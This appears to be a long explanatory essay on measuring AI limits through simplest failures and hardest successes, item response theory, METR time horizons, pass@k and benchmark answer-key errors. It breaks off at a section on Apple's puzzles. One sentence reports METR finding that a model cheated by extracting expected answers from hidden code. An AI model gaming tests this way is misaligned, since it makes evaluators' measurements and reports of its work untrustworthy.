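# The simplest questions AI fails: measuring its limits, and finding the problems that still need people

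## The proposal and the background it needs

One proposed way to find the limits of an AI system is to search for the simplest question it fails. A tester ranks questions from easy to hard, looks for the easiest one the system reliably gets wrong, and treats that level of difficulty as the system's limit. A companion method starts with the hardest problems and looks for the hardest one the system can solve. Both methods assume that a single level of difficulty separates everything the system can do from everything it can't, and that assumption may well be false.

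One question, then, is whether the simplest question a system fails can show where its ability ends. Another is which problems still benefit from a person's involvement. People can be useful even on problems well within the system's ability. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports that models help with references, code and proofs in mathematical work but still need a lot of supervision. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find the flaw in a promising argument, then reads it critically anyway. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics exists for the sake of understanding, and that answers are useful but not the goal. If so, people can still have work to do on a problem after AI has solved it.

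### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. Such a model learns by guessing the next word in a piece of text, and its guesses improve as it sees more text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia invents a language of 17 symbols to describe the puzzle. Each sentence lists the 16 squares of the scrambled board, then the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop once the tiles are in order. A model that learns to continue these sentences is in effect predicting moves. It learns only from examples, without being given the rules, and testing is the only way to find out whether it has learned the rules or something that merely resembles them.

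An agent is a language model connected to tools and left to work through many steps. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, runs one on unsolved mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an agent with a command line, a text editor, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It can hand parts of the job to subagents. It stops when it has a proof, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

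A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, so that different systems can take the same test. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, lists MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and GLUE (English comprehension) as saturated, and expects every test of fixed size to become so. SWE-bench Verified, a demanding programming test, is nearly saturated, with the best results near 100% according to InternetUA's *Найкращі моделі ШІ провалюють завдання для першокласників* (2026), which relays Stanford's AI Index 2026. According to the same article, models read an ordinary clock face correctly only about half the time.

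Besides saturation, another problem with a score is that the test's author chooses the range of questions, and that choice can hide a difference between two systems. Sato compares two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of freely downloadable models, on multiplication. One is about ten times the size of the other. With factors up to 20, neither makes a mistake, so a reader would conclude that the small one is just as good. With factors up to 99, the small one gets 93.2% right and the large one 98.6%.

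A score also depends on how often the model has to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 models on a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that people should find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, which makes the benchmark look like another saturated test. They averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues more broadly that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition (Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, 2026).

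### Open problems and Lean

An open problem is a question that no person or machine has answered yet. Open problems make attractive test questions because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, but the tester has no answer key to check the model's answers against.

Lean avoids this problem. It is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. In Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up, people first fix a Lean statement of the problem, and the model then submits a proof of that statement or of its negation. A checking program confirms that the submission proves exactly the agreed statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes Lean's core checker, the kernel. A plausible but wrong argument therefore fails. People still have to translate the problem into Lean correctly, since a valid proof of a mistranslated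 statement settles the wrong question.

Writing a proof in Lean can also take a lot of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a famous conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's library didn't yet contain. So a model that fails a Lean-based test may have failed at the mathematics or only at writing it in Lean.

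### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

A few years ago, people mocked language models for failing to multiply reliably (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In mid-2025, AI systems made headlines for winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that people were soon asking whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many say chess and Go have been. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

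Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accept that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. But they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they think damages mathematics.

AI still has limits on both the hardest and the easiest questions. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) said in October that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remained unsolved even after massive spending on computation, and that AI did far worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or come with little data. On the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, the best model in late November was GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4% on the consistency measure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First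 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

### Who has put the idea forward

Several people have proposed versions of the idea, for rather different purposes. One early version was a challenge to forecasters. In the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes asking a panel of eminent researchers for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. His question was about the simplest thing AI would still fail to do in the future, rather than the simplest thing it fails to do now. It forces people who say that AI is far from some goal to make a specific prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

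Test-writers collected easy questions that they expected models to miss. *Some problems that should be easy for people good at math* (Davis, 2022) lists 18 that a strong high-school student should be able to solve in a few minutes without pen and paper. One is whether an ellipse with a major axis of length 10 can have a circumference of 50. (It can't, because such an ellipse fits inside a circle of diameter 10, whose circumference is about 31.) Davis conjectured that these would be hard for the AI of 2022 and asked readers to test this. ARC Prize designs its ARC-AGI puzzles on the same principle. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* quotes a working definition under which artificial general intelligence arrives when nobody can find a problem that people can do and AI can't.

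A more recent collection, *BrainBench* (2026), has 100 questions meant to be trivial for people. Eight models from two companies were tested on it in early 2026, and all eight got the same three questions wrong in every run. *BrainBench* has no formal human scores for comparison, so only its authors' judgement supports the claim that people find those three questions easy.

Sato's version is the most exact. Fix a model, a type of problem and a prompt, and give every instance of the problem a size. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. Write *T*(*n*) for the set of all instances of size *n* or less, and *C* for the set of instances that the model answers correctly. The "Zero-Error Horizon" is then

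ZEH = max { *n* : *T*(*n*) ⊆ *C* },

the largest size up to which the model makes no mistake at all. An instance just past the horizon that the model gets wrong is the simplest failure for that type of problem. In January 2026 Sato reported a horizon of 126 for GPT-5.2 on multiplication. The model got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. On another task, deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of 1s, it failed at 11000. These results are for a model answering directly, without a calculator; with one, Sato notes, the horizon for multiplication might be infinite. Sato also says that the definition itself is not new, and what the paper adds is the discovery of how small the failures of a strong model can be.

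Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, came to the idea through hard problems and without AI in mind. In early 2023 Bloom began to collect, at first for personal use, the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. Bloom wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős never knew could solve the more obscure ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Bloom's blog as saying that the interesting and difficult problems left over would "serve to demonstrate the limits of our knowledge".

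AI companies then realised that they could use a single public list of unsolved problems as a benchmark. Bloom has criticised that use of the list because the problems differ widely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had put into them. Many of those that AI solved were forgotten questions that needed only small changes to well-known techniques. In August 2026 Bloom tried to identify the hard core in advance by choosing the 68 open problems that seemed most interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of them had been settled by 29 October, so even a hand-picked set can mark AI's limits only as of a particular date. Tao had complained in September that no clear frontier separates the problems AI can feasibly solve from those too hard for it.

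### Why the simplest failure and the hardest success differ

A difficulty ordering is a rule for deciding which of two questions is harder. Under such an ordering, a system's simplest failure is the easiest question it reliably gets wrong, and its hardest success is the hardest question it reliably gets right. If a system reliably answered every question up to some difficulty and reliably failed every harder one, these two questions would be adjacent in the ranking, so finding one would be enough to find the other.

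Real systems don't behave like that, even on multiplication. The largest Qwen2.5 model in Sato's tests makes its first mistake at size 43. But it gets 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, so about 7,900 of its correct answers involve a factor larger than 42. Researchers call it jagged ability when a system solves hard questions but fails some easier ones.

Further testing of such a system tends to widen the gap between the two measures. If the system and the conditions stay fixed, a newly found failure can only lower the simplest known failure, and a newly found success can only raise the hardest known success. To show that a question is the *simplest* failure, a tester has to check everything ranked below it. Sato can do that for small multiplications, but nobody can do it for questions in general. For the hardest success, one verified solution is enough to show that the system can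 solve a problem that hard at least once, but it is little evidence of how reliably the system does so. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a point from a 2026 lecture by Tao, that companies announce their successes and not their failures, which leaves outsiders with no success rate.

Which measure matters more depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone who wants new theorems can let a model fail a thousand times, because Lean rejects invalid proofs and the failures cost only money. A bank that lets a model move funds has no such filter, and one error in a simple sum could be expensive. Kelly and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's capability "ceiling" from its reliability "floor", and argue that standard benchmarks mostly measure the ceiling.

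The gap may exist partly because the ranking comes from people. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions graded from beginner to expert. On the topics hardest for the models, the people scored higher, and their scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. The models stayed close to random guessing at every level, so beginner questions on an unfamiliar topic were about as hard for them as expert ones.

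## What makes one question simpler than another

The trivia comparison used a ranking that people had made for people. On another ranking of the same questions, the models' scores might have fallen gradually too. Which failure counts as simplest depends on the ranking, so a definition of "simplest failure" has to include one.

Write *d*(*q*) for the difficulty of question *q*, a number that is higher for harder questions. Write *p*(*s*, *q*) for the chance that system *s* answers *q* correctly under a fixed prompt, set of tools and budget. Then pick a threshold *τ*, such as 50%. Within a given set of questions, the simplest failure has difficulty

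SF(*s*) = min { *d*(*q*) : *p*(*s*, *q*) < *τ* },

and the hardest success has difficulty

HS(*s*) = max { *d*(*q*) : *p*(*s*, *q*) ≥ *τ* }.

If the chance of success depends only on difficulty and falls steadily as difficulty rises, it stays below *τ* once it drops below *τ*. In that case, as the tester adds questions between the hardest success (HS) and the simplest failure (SF), the two converge on one point, the capability boundary. But if the system solves even one question that is harder than one it fails, HS − SF is positive, and its size measures how jagged the system's ability is.

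The gap is a crude measure because it depends on only two questions. One misprinted easy question, which the system "fails" by giving a sensible answer, can stretch the gap across most of the range. Subtracting difficulties also requires a scale on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. With only a ranking, a tester can count how many places apart the two questions are, but can't say how much harder one is.

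### One system, three simplest failures

In the following invented example, a system attempts eight questions and gets five right.

| Question | Adults who succeed | Skilled person's time | Words in the question | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Add 48 and 37 | 98% | 3 seconds | 4 | right |
| B. Follow written directions across a grid | 90% | 6 minutes | 200 | wrong |
| C. Find the wrong entry in an expense claim | 70% | 10 minutes | 300 | right |
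| D. Translate a short French letter | 10% | 3 minutes | 65 | right |
| E. Find the bug in a short program | 5% | 5 minutes | 80 | wrong |
| F. Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational | 4% | 2 minutes | 9 | right |
| G. Write a program to a specification | 2% | 5 hours | 250 | right |
| H. Prove a deep theorem with a short statement | under 1% | 40 hours | 12 | wrong |

Ranking the questions by the share of adults who succeed gives the order A to H, from easy to hard, and the simplest one AI fails is B, the directions. Ranking them by the time a skilled person needs gives A, F, D, E, B, C, G, H, and the simplest failure is E, the bug. Ranking them by the number of words gives A, F, H, D, E, B, G, C, and the simplest failure is H, a proof that takes a specialist a working week.

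From the same eight answers, one tester would report that the system can't follow directions that nine in ten adults can follow, and another that it first fails at a deep theorem. The hardest success is five places above the simplest failure when the questions are ranked by share of adults or by words, but only three places above it when they are ranked by time.

### Where each ordering breaks

Ranking questions by the share of people who answer correctly works badly for easy questions. If everyone in a sample gets two questions right, the sample can't rank them. With five people, as in the French trivia comparison, a question can have only six possible scores. A tester would need thousands of people to distinguish a question that one adult in 100 misses from one that one in 1,000 misses. Open problems can't be ranked this way either, because they all score zero. The ranking also depends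 on who takes the test, since a proof that most adults can't do is routine for a mathematician.

Working time can rank questions that every skilled person solves, and it means something outside the test. But nobody knows how long an unsolved problem takes. A task can also take a long time because it is tedious, not because it is difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to exclude such tasks by using only ones that people couldn't trivially split into independent pieces. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it would treat 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

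The length of a question is the easiest property to measure, but probably the worst guide to how simple the question is. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A request to find one sentence in ten million words of text is very long if the text counts as part of the question, but the work is simple. Length also depends on what the reader already knows, since a one-line statement in advanced geometry may rest on several chapters of definitions.

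Size orders the puzzles within a single family exactly, and Sato's horizon relies on that ordering. It doesn't work across families, because a multiplication of size 127 and a string of five digits have no common unit. Even within a family, size can misrank difficulty. Sato's rule takes the larger factor as the size, so 127 × 1 ranks as harder than 126 × 119.

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, found a less obvious case in Boolean satisfiability puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula with true-or-false variables, and the model has to decide whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true. Finding one such combination is enough to show that a formula is solvable, but showing that it is unsolvable means ruling out every combination. Llama3-70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, was right on 52.6% of the solvable formulas near the edge of its ability, but on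 only 15.9% of the unsolvable ones. When Sourav and Balwani told it to split the problem into cases and search for contradictions, its accuracy on a set of unsolvable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the model's method, which the size of the formula doesn't measure.

If a tester ranks open problems by how many years they have stayed open, the ranking will reflect neglect as well as difficulty. A problem that people have forgotten, like many of the Erdős problems that AI settled, can stay open as long as one that hundreds of people have tried to solve.

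The last candidate is the model's effort, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on contest mathematics in *Stop Before You Fail*. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state just before it began to reason, whether the model would solve a problem. Among the problems the models solved, those near the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those further away. Token counts therefore look like a reasonable way to rank solved problems by difficulty.

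Token counts work less well for failures, which the method is meant to find. Zhang and colleagues describe models that repeat themselves on hard questions until they run out of space, so the token count reflects the limit rather than the question. Other failures are short. Sourav and Balwani found that Llama3-8B's reasoning for wrong answers was about half as long as Qwen3-14B's reasoning for correct answers to the same formulas. Using a system's own behaviour to decide which of its failures should count as surprising is also somewhat circular.

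### Item response theory

Exam designers have a standard way to estimate difficulty from results. Item response theory takes the record of who answered what correctly, and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The question's discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes difficulty. When *θ* equals *b*, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1, a test-taker succeeds 88% of the time when ability is two units above the difficulty, and 12% of the time when it is two units below.

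If every question has the same *a*, a version known as the Rasch model, the equation puts every system's boundary at a single point. Solving *P* ≥ *τ* for *b* gives

*b* ≤ *θ* − (1/*a*) ln(*τ*/(1 − *τ*)).

The equation assumes that a system reaches the threshold on every question up to a certain difficulty and on none beyond it. Fitting the equation to a jagged system will therefore still produce a single boundary. The jaggedness shows up only as poor fit, for example when the system keeps failing a question on which the equation predicts a 95% chance of success.

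Letting *a* vary causes a different problem, because which of two questions is simpler can then depend on the test-taker's ability. Suppose question X has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and question Y has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1. A test-taker of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering X correctly and a 73% chance on Y. One of ability −1 has a 12% chance on X and 50% on Y. X is simpler only for the stronger test-taker, so no single ranking is right for both.

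A single *θ* can also hide differences between subjects. Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one index of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is behind Fable's 167.

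### A frontier with a width

In the equation, the chance of success falls gradually as questions get harder, so a system gets some questions right only some of the time. A cutoff at 50% would be arbitrary, and most people wouldn't call a 51% chance of success reliable. Sourav and Balwani instead place a model's frontier at the difficulty levels where its measured accuracy is between 30% and 90%. They wanted enough right and wrong answers to compare, and they call the rule "ad hoc" rather than a universal capability boundary.

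Five models were tested on satisfiability puzzles of increasing complexity. Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% at every level, so the test never reached that model's frontier. Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B dropped below 30% at the harder levels. Llama3-70B stayed inside the band from the second level to the fifth.

A tester could adapt this rule to the search for the simplest failure by counting a question as a reliable failure if the system's success rate on it is below 30%, and as a reliable success if the rate is above 90%. Even if the success rate falls smoothly as questions get harder, the two measures won't meet, because a band of questions with rates between 30% and 90% separates them. Under the Rasch model, this band runs from *b* = *θ* − 2.2/*a* to *b* = *θ* + 0.85/*a*. A small *a* makes the band wide, but that shouldn't count as jagged ability, which requires a reliable failure on a question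 easier than one the system reliably gets right.

### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind, combines item response theory with human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

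METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls. This is the equation of item response theory again, with the logarithm of *t* as difficulty and the logarithm of *h* as ability. In a March note, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as

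*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* = 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 73 seconds. Its success rate falls from 90% on tasks of about 13 minutes to 30% on tasks of about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. This is a serious gap for studying simple failures, since the failures that surprise people are on questions where they expect close to 99% success.

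Published time horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, and METR gives around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

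The trend is more trustworthy than any single value. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the available tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis also mattered more as models approached the top of the range. In March, METR noted that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update extends the range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

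The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks, because people differ in speed and METR's average leaves out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to account for both problems. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be as short as a little over four hours or as long as 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Errors that affect all the models alike mostly cancel out when one compares models over time, but they still distort the estimate of a particular model's limit.

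The time a task takes people may be an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Over the whole range, longer tasks were clearly harder for the systems, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is an example of the missing scale that Lewis complains about. The link between human time and difficulty can be even weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found human time a poor predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

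Success rates fall smoothly as tasks get longer on average, but individual tasks don't follow the curve. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. If each attempt were independent, with the chance of success that the standard curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The real figure was 83%. This supports the idea of a simplest failure, because it means that many failures are stable facts about a model and a task. But human time is a poor guide to finding them, since a model can reliably succeed at one task and reliably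 fail at another of the same length. A system's simplest failure may be well below its time horizon.

METR also has to decide how to treat attempts in which a model cheats, for instance by extracting the expected answer from hidden code. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up, and that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

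Unlike much real work, most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. The November update added some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index, which may account for part of the difference. But the error would have to be very large to account for a factor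 of 33, and METR itself expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Finally, the horizon depends on what the tester lets the model do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Astra's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so the comparison with a working week is only rough, but the same model can fail much simpler questions when it can't write out its reasoning.

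## What counts as a failure

To find the simplest question a system fails, a tester needs to know which questions it fails and how to rank them. One wrong answer isn't enough to show that the system fails a question. It may have got wrong a question it nearly always gets right, or it may have needed more attempts than the tester allowed. The answer key may be wrong, or the test may have measured something other than the intended ability. Well-known benchmarks have had all of these problems.

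### Failing by chance

Suppose a system has ability 3 on the scale of item response theory, and a question has difficulty −2. With *a* = 1, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) = 99.3%.

The system fails such a question about 0.7% of the time, so it will get about seven out of 1,000 wrong. A tester could publish those seven as surprisingly simple failures, even though the system has no special weakness on any of them. If the tester ran them again, the system would have a 95% chance of getting all seven right.

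Larger tests make the problem worse. The same system fails questions of difficulty −4 only 0.09% of the time, but it has a 60% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 such questions, and it should fail about nine of 10,000. A tester can make the simplest failure look as simple as they like by asking enough easy questions once each.

A system could also average 99.3% by always failing the same seven questions and always solving the other 993. Only repeated runs can distinguish it from a system that fails at random. Real failures seem to recur on the same questions more often than independent chance would predict, as METR found when it repeated its tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on contest mathematics that predicted success or failure with about 97% to 99% accuracy. Nobody could predict pure bad luck that well, so most of those failures probably had to do with the questions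 themselves.

### Failing for lack of attempts

Chance can also hide an ability. Let *p* be the chance that a model solves a question on one attempt. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a system has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, a tester who asks once has a 99% chance of recording a failure. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 299. Likewise, a system that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 attempts.

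A high pass@*k* is only useful if someone can recognise the correct attempt. It also means little when random guesses are often right, since coin flips would give a pass@10 of 99.9% on a yes-or-no question.

No run of failures can prove that *p* is zero. As a rule of thumb, *k* failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3/*k*, with 95% confidence. The rule is rough for small *k*. For ten failures it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. After a hundred failures, the limit is about 3%.

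The number of attempts is one part of a system's budget, along with money, time and tokens. Results also depend on elicitation, the prompts, tools and procedures a tester uses to get a model's best performance. With a poor prompt or a missing tool, a model can give the same wrong answer on every run, even if it could solve the problem with better elicitation.

### What any run had solved

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of these problems. Random guessing scores close to zero because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. The right-hand column below shows what pass@*k* would be if GPT-5 had the same 29% chance of solving each problem on each run.

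| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99.9% |

The last 16 runs added only four problems. GPT-5 must have solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so bad luck doesn't explain most of its misses. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran each another 100 times, and GPT-5 solved none of them. After 132 failures on a problem, a success rate above about 2% is unlikely, but a lower one is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step solution where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would succeed once in 1,024 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach.

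The token limit mattered too. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, GPT-5 scored 25% and ran out of tokens on 3% of the problems. With ten times as many, it scored 29% and never ran out.

Epoch AI also pooled these runs with 95 others from a range of models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%), although the best single run solved only 29%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other system did, so some of the other systems' failures probably came from the lack of search. By extrapolating from the shrinking gains from additional runs, Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs of all these models would solve less than 70% of the problems.

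Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, gives a smaller example of why one miss is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. It therefore solved four of the eight in only one run.

Whether any earlier model had solved a problem predicted well whether the next one would. Models had solved 13 of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted them. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, but only four of the other 35.

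The 70% estimate described the models of October 2025, and better models passed it within eight months. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the 290 easier problems in a single run (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers and 88% on Tier 4 (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which amounts to missing one problem.

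### Wrong answer keys

Some of the improvement came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so 42% of the benchmark had contained errors. In the 2025 study, Epoch AI had cited an estimated error rate of 7% and assumed 10% to be safe.

Some of the errors, though not all, caused correct answers to be recorded as failures. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Errors in a benchmark may therefore have little effect on a comparison between models but still distort an estimate of what any of them can't do. They also cast doubt on the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times. If errors were spread evenly, about four of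 the ten contained one, and the share was probably higher among problems that no model had solved.

The risk is greater when test-writers choose questions because models fail them, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions in many subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe the exam as a response to older tests on which models had scored above 90%. Experts submitted questions, and the organisers tried them on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low.

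This filter removes a much larger share of the good questions than of the faulty ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter rejects 760 good questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly will appear to fail. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. It would rise to 34% if the models could answer 90% of the good questions, so the problem grows as models improve. Expert review after the filter can catch the faulty questions, but only if the reviewers work out the answers themselves.

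Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse used both AI and human reviewers, so that figure is uncertain. If it is right, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score only about 71% on them, and a reader might mistake the missing 29 points for a limit of AI.

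FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. In February, Texas A&M (2026) still described the full exam as one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human experts. It also noted that the organisers keep many questions hidden so that models can't memorise the answers. This helps prevent false successes, but outsiders can't check the hidden answers, so false failures are harder to find.

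### The Apple puzzles

A question can have a correct answer key and still test the wrong thing. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on progressively larger versions of four puzzles.

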